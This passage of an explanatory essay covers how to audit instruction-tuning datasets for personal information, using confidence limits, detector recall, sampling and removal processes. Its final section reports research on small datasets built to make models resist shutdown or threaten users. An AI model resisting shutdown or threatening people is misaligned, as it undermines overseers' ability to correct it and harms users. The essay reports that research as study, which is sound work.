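The larger q is, the smaller this chance becomes. The usual upper limit is the value of q at which it falls to 5%:

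(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. For 1,000 clean records, the limit is about 0.3%, or 156 records in the whole dataset.

Hanley and Lippman-Hand published this "rule of three" in 1983. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no complications among their patients. The paper applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. Depending on the series, the true risk could still have been as high as 0.4% or 12%. The rule is a good approximation for samples of more than 30 and is close even for 20, where it gives 15% instead of 14%.

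People need a special rule because the ordinary formula for a margin of error fails when a search finds nothing. It gives 0% plus or minus 0%, as if the sample had proved that the true rate is zero. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997) notes that medical studies with no adverse events commonly don't report an interval.

The limit of 156 means that if the dataset contained 156 cases, about 95% of samples of this size would include at least one. It doesn't mean that there is a 95% probability of fewer than 156 cases. The limit also assumes that readers notice every case. If they notice only 70%, it rises to 0.3% / 0.7, or about 0.43% of the dataset, which is about 223 records.

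At the other extreme, the dataset might contain a single passport number. A sample of 1,000 records has only a 1.9% chance of including it. Reading 1,000 records therefore works well for checking whether personal information is common, but very poorly for checking whether there is any.

### A worst case is not a best guess

The upper limit is easy to misuse when comparing datasets. If somebody reads 100 records of one dataset and finds nothing, the limit is 3%. If somebody reads 1,000 records of another and finds five cases, the best estimate is 0.5%. Comparing those two numbers would make the first dataset look worse, but only because somebody has read fewer of its records. As Eypasch points out, a smaller sample raises the limit but not the true risk.

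*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper limits chosen out of caution can backfire when people use them in later calculations, and recommends starting from what is already known about the rate. Suppose that earlier checks of 10,000 records from similar datasets found 20 real cases. Adding 1,000 clean records makes 20 in 11,000, which suggests about 95 cases in a dataset of 52,000. If the datasets are similar, this estimate is more useful than the upper limit of 156 for deciding how much cleaning to pay for.

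The estimate depends on the starting assumption even when that assumption is meant to be neutral, because there is more than one standard way to be neutral. If every rate from 0% to 100% is treated as equally likely at the start, the average estimate after 1,000 clean records is about 52 cases. The Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%, leads to an average estimate of about 26 from the same data. The choice between them matters much less once the sample contains a few real cases.

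### Estimating what a detector missed

Most checkers run a detector first, so the interesting records are the ones it didn't flag. Checking a random sample of them gives an estimate of the detector's recall.

Suppose that a detector flags 50 of the 52,000 records and that a reader confirms 40 of them. That leaves 51,950 unflagged records. Somebody reads 1,000 of these at random and finds two real cases. The calculation is:

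- missed cases: 2/1,000 × 51,950 ≈ 104
- all cases: 40 + 104 = 144
- recall: 40/144 ≈ 28%

The detector's precision was 80%, so anyone who read only the flagged records would have thought that it worked well.

The sample contained only two missed cases, and another could easily have contained none or five. The 95% confidence interval for the total number of missed cases runs from about 13 to 374, which puts recall between roughly 10% and 76%. That interval is wide, but it still rules out the claim that the detector found nearly everything. Finding 20 cases in 10,000 unflagged records would give the same estimate of 28% recall with a much narrower interval, about 20% to 39%.

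If the 1,000 unflagged records had contained no cases, the estimate would have been zero missed cases and 100% recall. But by the rule of three, there could be up to 156 missed cases, and recall could be as low as 40/196, or 20%. When the material is rare, a detector can therefore miss most cases even if a sample of unflagged records contains none.

The result also depends on how carefully people read the sample. If they notice only 70% of the cases, the two they found suggest about 148 missed cases instead of 104, and estimated recall falls to 21%. If they overlook both, estimated recall is 100%. *STAIRS Redux* (Blair, 1996) makes this point about tests of search engines, where a careless search for missed documents gives a higher recall figure than a persistent one because it finds fewer of them. When a report gives a high recall, it is therefore worth asking how thoroughly people looked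 for missed cases.

### One image in 50,000

*RedCaps* (Desai, Kaul and colleagues, 2021) reports a check of this kind on 12,011,111 captioned images from Reddit. It is a rare case in which a dataset's makers counted what their filters had let through, although the dataset isn't for instruction tuning.

They first removed every image in which software detected a face with at least 90% confidence, to protect people who hadn't expected to appear online. They then used a second model to remove images that looked pornographic. They reviewed 5,000 random images flagged by each filter to measure its precision, then reviewed 50,000 random images from what remained. The table adds an estimate of each filter's recall, calculated from their counts. "NSFW" stands for "not safe for work".

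| | Faces | NSFW images |
|---|---|---|
| Images removed | 1.2 million | 87,000 |
| Real cases in 5,000 flagged images | 1,615 | 65 |
| Estimated real cases removed | 388,000 | 1,130 |
| Real cases in 50,000 remaining images | 79 | 1 |
| Estimated real cases remaining | 19,000 | 240 |
| Estimated recall | 95% | 82% |

The estimate for faces is fairly solid. With 79 finds, the 95% interval for the number remaining is roughly 15,000 to 24,000. The estimate of 240 NSFW images depends on a single find. To get an upper limit, the 3 in the rule of three has to change, because the question is now how high the rate could be if a sample this large usually contained more than one case. If m is the average number of cases in samples of this size, the chance of finding none or one is approximately

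(1 + m)e⁻ᵐ.

This falls to 5% when m is about 4.74, so the limit is 4.74/50,000 × 12,011,111, or about 1,140 images. If that many remained, the filter would have caught only about half of the NSFW images it was meant to remove.

Desai and colleagues describe the number of missed images as extremely low. That is true relative to the size of the collection, since even 1,140 missed images would be fewer than one in 10,000. They also say that a small number of NSFW images may remain. Both statements fit the evidence, but "we reviewed 50,000 images and found one" is more informative than either.

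They removed about 24,000 more image-caption pairs because the captions contained words from a blocklist. They report neither this filter's precision nor an estimate of what it missed, and explain in a note that the filtering is "deterministic (string matching)". The filter treats the same caption the same way every time, but it still misses derogatory captions that contain no listed word. Of the three filters, this one is the most like the word lists people use on instruction-tuning datasets, and it is the only one without a count of misses.

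### Comparing two detectors

If nobody can read thousands of unflagged records, two detectors can provide a rougher estimate. Suppose that one finds 60 real cases, the other finds 50, and 30 cases appear in both lists. The second detector found 30 of the first one's 60, so its recall seems to be about 50%. If its 50 cases are half of the total, there are 100 in all:

60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

Together the detectors found 80 different cases, so about 20 remain undetected. Biologists use the same method to count fish. They mark the fish in a first catch and see how many marked fish turn up in a second. The earlier estimate of toxic user turns in WildChat, based on Detoxify and OpenAI's Moderation service, also used this method.

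The method requires removing false alarms from both lists first. It also assumes that the cases one detector finds are no easier than average for the other. This is rarely true of detectors for personal information. Almost any tool can easily find the name in "My name is John Smith", while "skye" is difficult for most.

Suppose that a dataset really contains 200 cases, half easy and half hard, and that each detector finds 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. Each finds 100 cases. If their misses are otherwise independent, they have 64 easy cases and 4 hard ones in common, so the estimate is

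100 × 100 / 68 ≈ 147.

It is 53 short, because the detectors agree on the easy cases and this makes both of them look better than they are.

Cases that neither tool can find don't affect the estimate. If the dataset in the first example also contained 100 medical histories without a name, and both detectors looked only for names, they would still find 60 and 50 cases with 30 in common. The estimate would stay at 100, although the true number would be 200. A confidence interval, which runs from about 84 to 115 in the first example, doesn't help because it accounts only for chance in which cases each detector caught.

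The estimate can also be too high if one detector is better at email addresses and the other at names, because they will have few cases in common. When they have none in common, the formula divides by zero. In practice, the detectors are more likely to miss the same cases, because people tend to build them for the same familiar kinds of personal information. The estimate is then best read as a minimum.

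### The lawyers who thought they had found most of the documents

The best-known measurement of how badly people can misjudge their own searches comes from a lawsuit. In the late 1970s, the City of San Francisco was suing the contractors who had built the Bay Area's rapid transit system. The suit was for $237 million, according to Blair. One of the defendants had put just under 40,000 documents, about 350,000 pages, into STAIRS, an IBM program that searched their full text for words and combinations of words.

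Blair and Maron (1985), in *An Evaluation of Retrieval Effectiveness for a Full-Text Document-Retrieval System*, tested such a system with the two main defence lawyers in a lawsuit. The lawyers wrote 51 requests for information, and two paralegals who knew the case and the software turned them into searches. The lawyers read the results and asked for changes as often as they liked. A search ended only when the lawyer stated in writing that it had found more than 75% of the relevant documents.

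The researchers then looked for what the searches had missed. They sampled documents that had nearly matched, because fewer than 2% of the documents were relevant to most requests and a random sample of the whole collection would have had to be very large. If a search required four terms, for example, they took documents that contained some of the four but not all, which allows 14 combinations. They mixed these samples in with other documents, and the lawyers judged them without knowing which were which.

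For the 40 requests used in the calculation, average precision was 79% and average recall was 20%. The best search found 78.7% of the relevant documents and the worst found 2.8%. The recall figures are probably too high, because relevant documents that didn't come close to matching a search could not enter the samples.

The searches failed because people had described the same thing in so many ways. The lawyers wanted everything about a certain accident, and the paralegals searched for "accident" together with the relevant names. Critics of what had happened used that word, but people who might have been to blame wrote about an "unfortunate situation" or a "difficulty", and the minutes of one meeting began with someone remarking that they all knew why they were there. In another case, Blair and Maron found that people had also called "trap correction" the "wire warp", the "shunt correction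 system", the "Roman circle method" and the "air truck". They followed this trail for more than 40 hours and ran out of time before reaching the end.

When a lawyer personally repeated five of the paralegals' searches, average recall was 15.2%, compared with 10.7% for the paralegals, a difference small enough to be chance. Five searches were too few to detect anything but a large improvement, so this null result, too, is only weak evidence that the paralegals weren't the reason recall was low.

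The lawyers could not notice the problem, because they saw only what the searches returned, and most of it was useful. Blair quotes an earlier researcher, Don Swanson, who called this the "fallacy of abundance", the impression, after finding a lot on a subject, that little remains hidden. Someone who has removed 5,000 email addresses from a dataset is in the same position, since the count would be the same whether 50 addresses remained or 20,000.

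Salton (1986), a leading researcher on text search, replied that STAIRS's performance, at 20% recall, was typical of the automatic systems then in use. That is a fair defence of STAIRS, but it makes the lawyers' overconfidence more worrying, because it suggests that users of other systems were making the same mistake. According to Blair, IBM had claimed that its own internal studies found recall of 80–90%.

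The 20% figure doesn't carry over to today's dataset checks. An email address has a fixed format, while people can describe an accident in many ways, and a modern language model would probably recognize from context that "unfortunate situation" meant an accident. The closest comparison is a keyword search for harassment or for people's medical problems, where the checker also has to guess which words people used. The study covers only one collection, although Blair and Maron give a general reason to expect low recall in large ones. A single common word returned thousands of documents, so the paralegals added more required words to get a manageable number, and each added word excluded some relevant documents.

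Brigham and colleagues read only the WildChat conversations in which their detector had found at least four types of personal information. If a conversation contains exactly four types, and the detector has a 70% chance of finding each one, independently of the others, the chance that it meets this threshold is 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

### When cases come in clusters

The rule of three applies only if the checker picks records independently and at random. People often choose more convenient samples, such as the first thousand rows or a few whole files. This does little harm if the personal information is evenly spread, but it is often concentrated in a few places. One user may paste in hundreds of customer letters, or one source may contain nearly all the names.

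Suppose that a dataset of 52,000 records is split into 520 files of 100 records each, and that five of the files consist entirely of customer letters. These 500 letters make up almost 1% of the dataset. A checker who draws 1,000 records at random from the whole dataset has less than a one in 10,000 chance of missing them all. A checker who picks ten files at random and reads them completely also reads 1,000 records, but has a 91% chance of finding no letters. This checker learns very little from the rest of a file after reading its first record, so the sample is effectively closer in size to ten records than to 1,000.

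A proper random sample solves that problem, but it can still be too small for the part of the dataset that matters. A sample of 1,000 records divided evenly among the 62 older datasets that make up FLAN would include about 16 from AESLC, the collection of Enron emails. Sixteen clean records would be compatible with personal information in up to 17% of AESLC. The other 984 records don't lower this figure, because checking film reviews or grammar questions doesn't show what is in Enron employees' emails.

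Rare cases are hard to find even when they aren't clustered. If there are only 20 in the 52,000 records, a random sample of 1,000 will miss all of them 68% of the time. To have a 95% chance of including at least one, the checker would have to read about 7,200 records.

### When a search has no chance of success

Some detectors cannot find certain kinds of information at all. The version of Presidio tested on court judgments, for example, could not find case numbers. For such a category, s is zero, so a clean result multiplies the odds of a problem by 1 − 0 = 1. The odds stay the same no matter how many clean results that detector returns.

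Repeating a search is less informative than it seems, even when the search can succeed. If ten independent searches each had a 0.08 chance of finding a problem that was present, and all ten found nothing, they would together lower the estimated probability of a problem from 50% to 30%. But ten runs of the same script on the same file count as only one search.

A detector can have high average recall and still miss every item in one category. Suppose that a test set contains 90 email addresses and 10 descriptions of people whom their neighbours would recognise, and that a detector finds all the addresses and none of the descriptions, for a recall of 90%. If the same detector then finds nothing in a new dataset, putting 0.9 into Bayes' rule would lower the probability that the dataset contains personal information from 50% to 9%. That is too high for email addresses, since the detector found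 every one in the test, and too low for the descriptions, for which the probability should still be 50%.

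## What would a more reliable check involve?

A more reliable check combines searches that fail in different ways and measures how much they miss. Suppose a team is about to publish an instruction-tuning dataset of 52,000 records. A language model wrote 30,000 of them in English, and the team rewrote 12,000 from older English datasets. The other 10,000 are real chats, 8,000 in English and 2,000 in Turkish. This team and its results are invented, but the figures from named studies are real.

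### Before the search

The team first writes down what counts as a finding. It counts anything that names or could identify a private person, including a medical history without a name, and any working password or key. It doesn't count public figures, companies or fictional characters. For offensive content, it counts an insult in a training answer but not a refusal to write one. Two people then apply these rules to the same 50 records and reword any rule they understood differently. This step takes about a day and avoids the problem with the earlier chat studies, whose rates are hard to compare because the studies counted different things.

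The team should also decide in advance how high a detector's recall must be, because otherwise they may be tempted to accept whatever figure a test produces. *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset* (2026) calculates a minimum recall for search data that Google's parent company, Alphabet, anonymised under the EU's Digital Markets Act. Using a model of acceptable risk, the researchers calculate that the detector needs a recall of at least 0.8814 if a query contains one identifier. They don't know the recall of the tool Alphabet used, so they can't say whether it reached that level.

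Next, the team splits the records by origin and language. This takes an hour if every record has a source label, and perhaps days if someone has to reconstruct the sources. Without the split, thousands of harmless model-written records could hide a serious problem in the chats. The split also shows which languages the team can't read. If nobody on the team reads Turkish, the team can hire someone who does or leave out the Turkish chats, but it can't report unread chats as checked.

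### Running and testing the detectors

The team then runs patterns for contact details and ID numbers, a scanner for passwords and keys, a name recogniser for each language, toxicity classifiers, and a language model running on the team's own computers. At the speeds Yashwant and colleagues reported for short documents, checking 52,000 records would take about ten seconds with the patterns and about 33 minutes with Presidio. A language model would take five and a half days if it handled one record at a time. Setting up the tools and reviewing what they flag might take a person three more days.

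Using several detectors helps only if they cover different types of information. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of 400,000 documents, compared four detectors with human annotations. The auditors recorded eleven sensitive types, but seven of them were not covered by any of the detectors, so running all four would still have left those seven unsearched. All four covered US social security numbers, but Presidio found 97% of the documents that contained one, while Microsoft's Azure service found 70%. In WildChat, Azure found many details that Presidio missed, so neither tool is better for everything. A table of categories and detectors takes an hour to make and shows which categories no tool covers.

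To measure recall, the team plants invented items in a copy of the dataset and counts how many the detectors find. The items need realistic formats. Vats and colleagues used numbers that belong to nobody but have valid checksums, the digits that software uses to verify a number. A detector that verifies checksums would correctly reject a number with an invalid checksum, and the test would then understate the detector's recall.

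*CyberCane* (2026), a study of phishing detection, describes such a test of a tool that removes personal details. The researchers inserted personal details 4,000 times across 200 emails, some after a cue such as "My SSN is" and some without one. They excluded 63 insertions because the name recogniser had also reacted to the markers around the planted text. Each combination of detail type and cue was tested about 195 times, so even if the tool found every one, the lower 95% confidence limit on its recall would be 98%.

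A planting test takes a day or two and exposes a script that reads the wrong column or a model that refuses to answer. But planted items are easier to find than natural ones, as *CyberCane* warns. When people checked natural identifiers in 28 emails, they found that the tool had missed 8 of the 25 personal ones (32%, with a confidence interval from 12.5% to 56.3%). A poor score on planted items is therefore a clear warning, but a good score still needs to be confirmed on real records.

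### Reading what the detectors passed

The team now reads random records that no detector flagged: 600 English chats and 300 records from each of the other three groups. At one minute for a short record and two for a chat, these 1,500 records take 40 hours. This step takes the most time, but readers can notice kinds of personal information that nobody thought to search for or plant. To test the readers as well, a colleague mixes 50 invented cases into the records, and the readers notice 45.

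Suppose they also find four real cases: three Turkish phone numbers with unusual spacing and one recognisable medical history in an English chat. The team improves its phone pattern and its instructions to the language model, runs both again and finds dozens more. It then has to spend another 30 hours reading 900 new chats, because it designed the improvements around the first sample. Suppose the readers find nothing this time. The team should still report the first sample, because a team that kept drawing new samples until one contained no cases would eventually succeed by luck.

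Reading also shows people's private details to more strangers, which is why Subramani and colleagues advise against outsourcing it. Kirk and colleagues warn that repeated exposure to harmful text can cause vicarious trauma in readers, which is distress from other people's suffering or abuse. They recommend briefing readers beforehand, checking in with them regularly, limiting how much they read and providing psychological support. They also suggest masking harmful words, though a reader can't judge an insult without seeing it. A larger sample gives a better estimate of what remains, but it also exposes readers to more harmful text and shows them more private details.

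Finally, the team runs every detector again on the exact file it will upload and publishes the file's hash, a code that changes if anything in the file changes. This takes little more than an hour of somebody's time. The rerun catches cases where a cleaning script skipped a column or a colleague chose the uncleaned file. Later users can compare the hash with that of their own copy to see whether the check applies to it.

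### Two ways to report the same check

The team could publish one sentence:

> We checked the dataset and found no personal information.

Or it could publish this:

> We checked version 1.0 (hash in the release notes) in November 2026. We looked for anything that names or could identify a private person, and for working credentials. We did not count public figures or fictional characters. We used patterns for American, British and Turkish contact details and ID numbers, a credential scanner, name recognisers for English and Turkish, and a language model. The release notes list their versions. We masked details in 455 records. In tests with planted items, the tools together found 99% of email addresses, 94% of names and 62% of health details. We then read 1,500 random unflagged records and found four cases, all in chats. We improved the tools, read 900 new chats (600 English, 300 Turkish)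 and found none. For the model-written and rewritten records, we rely on the first sample, which included 300 of each. Our readers noticed 45 of 50 invented cases. Allowing for the cases they missed, our 95% upper limits for records that still contain personal information are 330 of the 30,000 model-written records, 130 of the 12,000 rewritten ones, 45 of the 8,000 English chats and 22 of the 2,000 Turkish chats. We did not try to identify anyone through web searches, look for phone numbers from other countries, or test whether acquaintances could recognise someone.

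Authors could answer "yes" on ACL Rolling Review's checklist with either version, but readers can do much more with the second. Someone building a medical assistant can see that the tools missed over a third of the planted health details, and can search for health details first. Someone else might read another 600 random English chats from the same version of the dataset. If they are as careful as the first readers and also find nothing, the two samples together lower the limit from 45 to about 22. A Turkish speaker in Germany might notice that nobody looked for German phone numbers, and run that search in a few minutes.

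A matching statement on offensive content would name each classifier, its version and its threshold. The dataset card for *sharetrawl*, a collection of 244,484 publicly shared chats, comes close to this. A cheap model screened out conversations it judged harmless, and a stronger model scored the rest. The stronger model also scored a sample of 2,000 from the 151,783 conversations screened out, and flagged one. From this, the maintainers estimate that the cheap model missed about 76 harmful conversations, with an upper bound of 429.

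Almost no other dataset's makers report that much, but the second check also relied on a model. If both models miss politely worded abuse, the estimate leaves it out. The maintainers acknowledge that the labels are model judgements rather than ground truth. A person could read a few hundred of the 2,000 rejected conversations in a couple of days to check whether the stronger model's judgements are reliable.

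### Is this too expensive for a small team?

The whole procedure would take one person about three weeks, more than half of it spent reading. Two students who want to release a dataset with their paper may not have that much time. If a conference demanded the full procedure, some people would probably stop publishing their data, and others would fill in the form without doing the work. Even three weeks wouldn't be enough to find very rare cases.

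The objection is strong against requiring every step, but much weaker against requiring the quick ones. Stating the dataset version, the search method and the categories not tested takes half an hour and makes even a small check useful to others. Running pattern searches and a credential scanner takes an afternoon and finds the items that strangers can most easily misuse.

Reading 300 random chats takes ten hours and is probably the best use of a small team's remaining time. If 2% of the chats contained personal information, a sample of 300 would have less than a one in 400 chance of containing none of them. For this dataset, it makes sense to read only a few dozen of the model-written records. The students could skip the planting test and the language model, as long as they report this.

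A small team can also publish less. If nobody on the team can read Turkish, leaving out 2,000 Turkish chats avoids the work of checking them, but Turkish speakers lose data that may be hard to replace. A team that only reuses a dataset can rely on a detailed statement from the publisher and check only what the statement doesn't cover.

### Removal requests and restricted access

Since some cases will remain, people need a way to report them after release. The dataset's makers can't always contact those affected. WildChat's users, for example, didn't have to create an account or give any personal information, according to the Allen Institute for AI. A private email address on the dataset card would be a simple solution, provided somebody reads the messages.

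The arrangements for *sharetrawl* go further. The maintainers approve each request for access by hand. Users must agree not to identify anyone, not to pass the data on, and to delete any conversation that the maintainers tell them has been removed. When the maintainers remove a conversation, they also erase earlier versions of the dataset, because it would still be available there.

Approving users by hand gives the maintainers a list of people to notify, which anonymous downloads wouldn't provide. They still can't force anybody to delete a copy, and the unauthorised copy of LMSYS-Chat-1M shows that some people ignore a dataset's terms. Erasing old versions also prevents researchers from repeating earlier work on exactly the same data.

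The process for requesting a removal is less well designed. People have to post the link to the conversation on the dataset's discussion page, which may draw attention to the text they want to hide. They also need to have the link, and a patient whose doctor pasted a letter into a chatbot wouldn't have it or any reason to suspect that the conversation exists.

### Search tools help both sides

A search tool would let that patient look for their own name, but it wouldn't help them much unless someone acted on what they found. Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023) describe such a tool in *The ROOTS Search Tool*. It searches ROOTS, the 1.6-terabyte collection of text used to train the BLOOM language model. They present searching for one's own details as the first step towards having them removed, and users can flag a result and explain the problem. However, the group that governed the data operated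 only as long as the project, so the flags were mainly material for future research.

An ordinary text search is fast enough for 52,000 records, but newer tools can search far more text. *Infini-gram* (2024) introduced an engine for collections of trillions of tokens. It sorts every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow it, which puts all copies of a phrase next to each other, so the engine can find them in a few dozen steps. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a compressed index to save space. *OLMoTrace* (2025) uses the original engine to match a model's answers with its training data in about 4.5 seconds. Its index includes 1.7 million documents from instruction tuning and other late training stages.

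These engines find every copy of an exact phrase, so they work well for someone looking for their own email address, but they miss misspelled names and descriptions that leave the name out. They work just as well for someone looking for another person's address. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their tool could make personal information and toxic text in the training data easier to find, and Piktus and colleagues say that theirs could help malicious users gather information from several sources.

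An auditor who quotes a record word for word can easily lead readers to its author. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built *WildVis*, a website that searches WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M in about half a second, compared with 19 minutes for a simple program. They searched for a phrase that Brigham and colleagues had quoted from a journalist's chat and got exactly one result. Clicking on the user's hashed internet address brought up all 15 of that user's conversations from the study.

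In another test, they searched for "Visa Officer" in conversations from which software had removed personal details. They found a user who apparently worked for an immigration firm and had disclosed sensitive information about clients. The marks the software left behind helped them find this user. The same method can help an auditor report a problem or a blackmailer find victims.

A skilled attacker can download a public dataset and search it without a website, so closing the website would mostly stop people without technical skills, including those looking for their own information. The case for limiting a search tool is stronger when access to the full data is restricted, as it is with ROOTS. People have to apply for the full collection, and the search tool shows at most 128 words at a time and masks the personal details it detects. A public search tool for chats could also leave out the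 link between conversations by the same user, which researchers need but people searching for their own phone number don't.

Another option is to publish only hashes, so that people can check for something they already know. The *sharetrawl* maintainers do this for links to conversations, which are long and hard to guess. Publishing hashes of phone numbers would be unsafe, because someone could hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers and see which match.

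### Effects on the trained model

Even a thorough check of the records doesn't show what a model will learn from them. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of removing email addresses from training data. They inserted addresses from the Enron emails into Wikipedia text, using each address only once, and fine-tuned the GPT-2-XL model on the result. They then gave the model 25,000 prompts and recorded which addresses it produced.

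They deleted those addresses from the data, trained the original model again and repeated the prompts. The new model produced addresses that the first had not revealed. The same prompts stopped yielding new addresses only after four rounds of deletion. Deleting a random 10% of the addresses also exposed new ones. To check whether this was chance variation between training runs, the researchers trained five more models without deleting anything. These revealed fewer addresses than the models trained after deletions. The newly exposed addresses had probably been close to memorised from the start.

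Removing personal information can still protect people overall. In another experiment, a model trained on all the addresses generated 283 of them, while one trained on half generated only 57. Adding addresses also made the model up to about 7.5 times as likely to generate the ones already in the data. But a removal can expose a few people who were safe before, so developers should test the new model for everyone's details, not only those they deleted. The study covers only email addresses and mainly used a model from 2019, so the size of the effect in current models may be quite different.

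A dataset can also change a model's behaviour in ways unrelated to personal information or insults. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes using automated searches to create 6,575 small instruction-tuning datasets that each cause one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or threatening the user. One contains everyday questions and answers unrelated to distress, but a model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies.

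Ye and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the datasets and predict one behaviour, from the list of eight, that each would cause. The 21 researchers who passed an attention check made 168 predictions, and 63% were correct. Random guessing would have scored 50%, because many of the datasets cause several of the behaviours. Counting only the behaviour that Ye and colleagues intended each dataset to cause, the researchers were right 21% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. A version of GPT-5.6 scored 86% on the first measure and 57% on the second.

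The model's 86% is less impressive given that about 67% of the datasets in the test made models more likely to resist shutdown. Giving that answer every time would have scored about 67%, slightly better than the human readers, and the model often gave it when it missed the intended behaviour. The readers also saw only ten records at first, and in 65% of the trials they didn't open any more.

Ye and colleagues searched for datasets with surprising effects, so these figures don't show how common such effects are in ordinary data. Each dataset had only about 150 synthetic records, and the effects were often modest. But 72% of the datasets also had the intended effect on all five other models tested. To look for such an effect in the 52,000 records, the team would have to train a model on them and test its behaviour, preferably more than once, because some effects disappeared when Ye and colleagues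 repeated the training.
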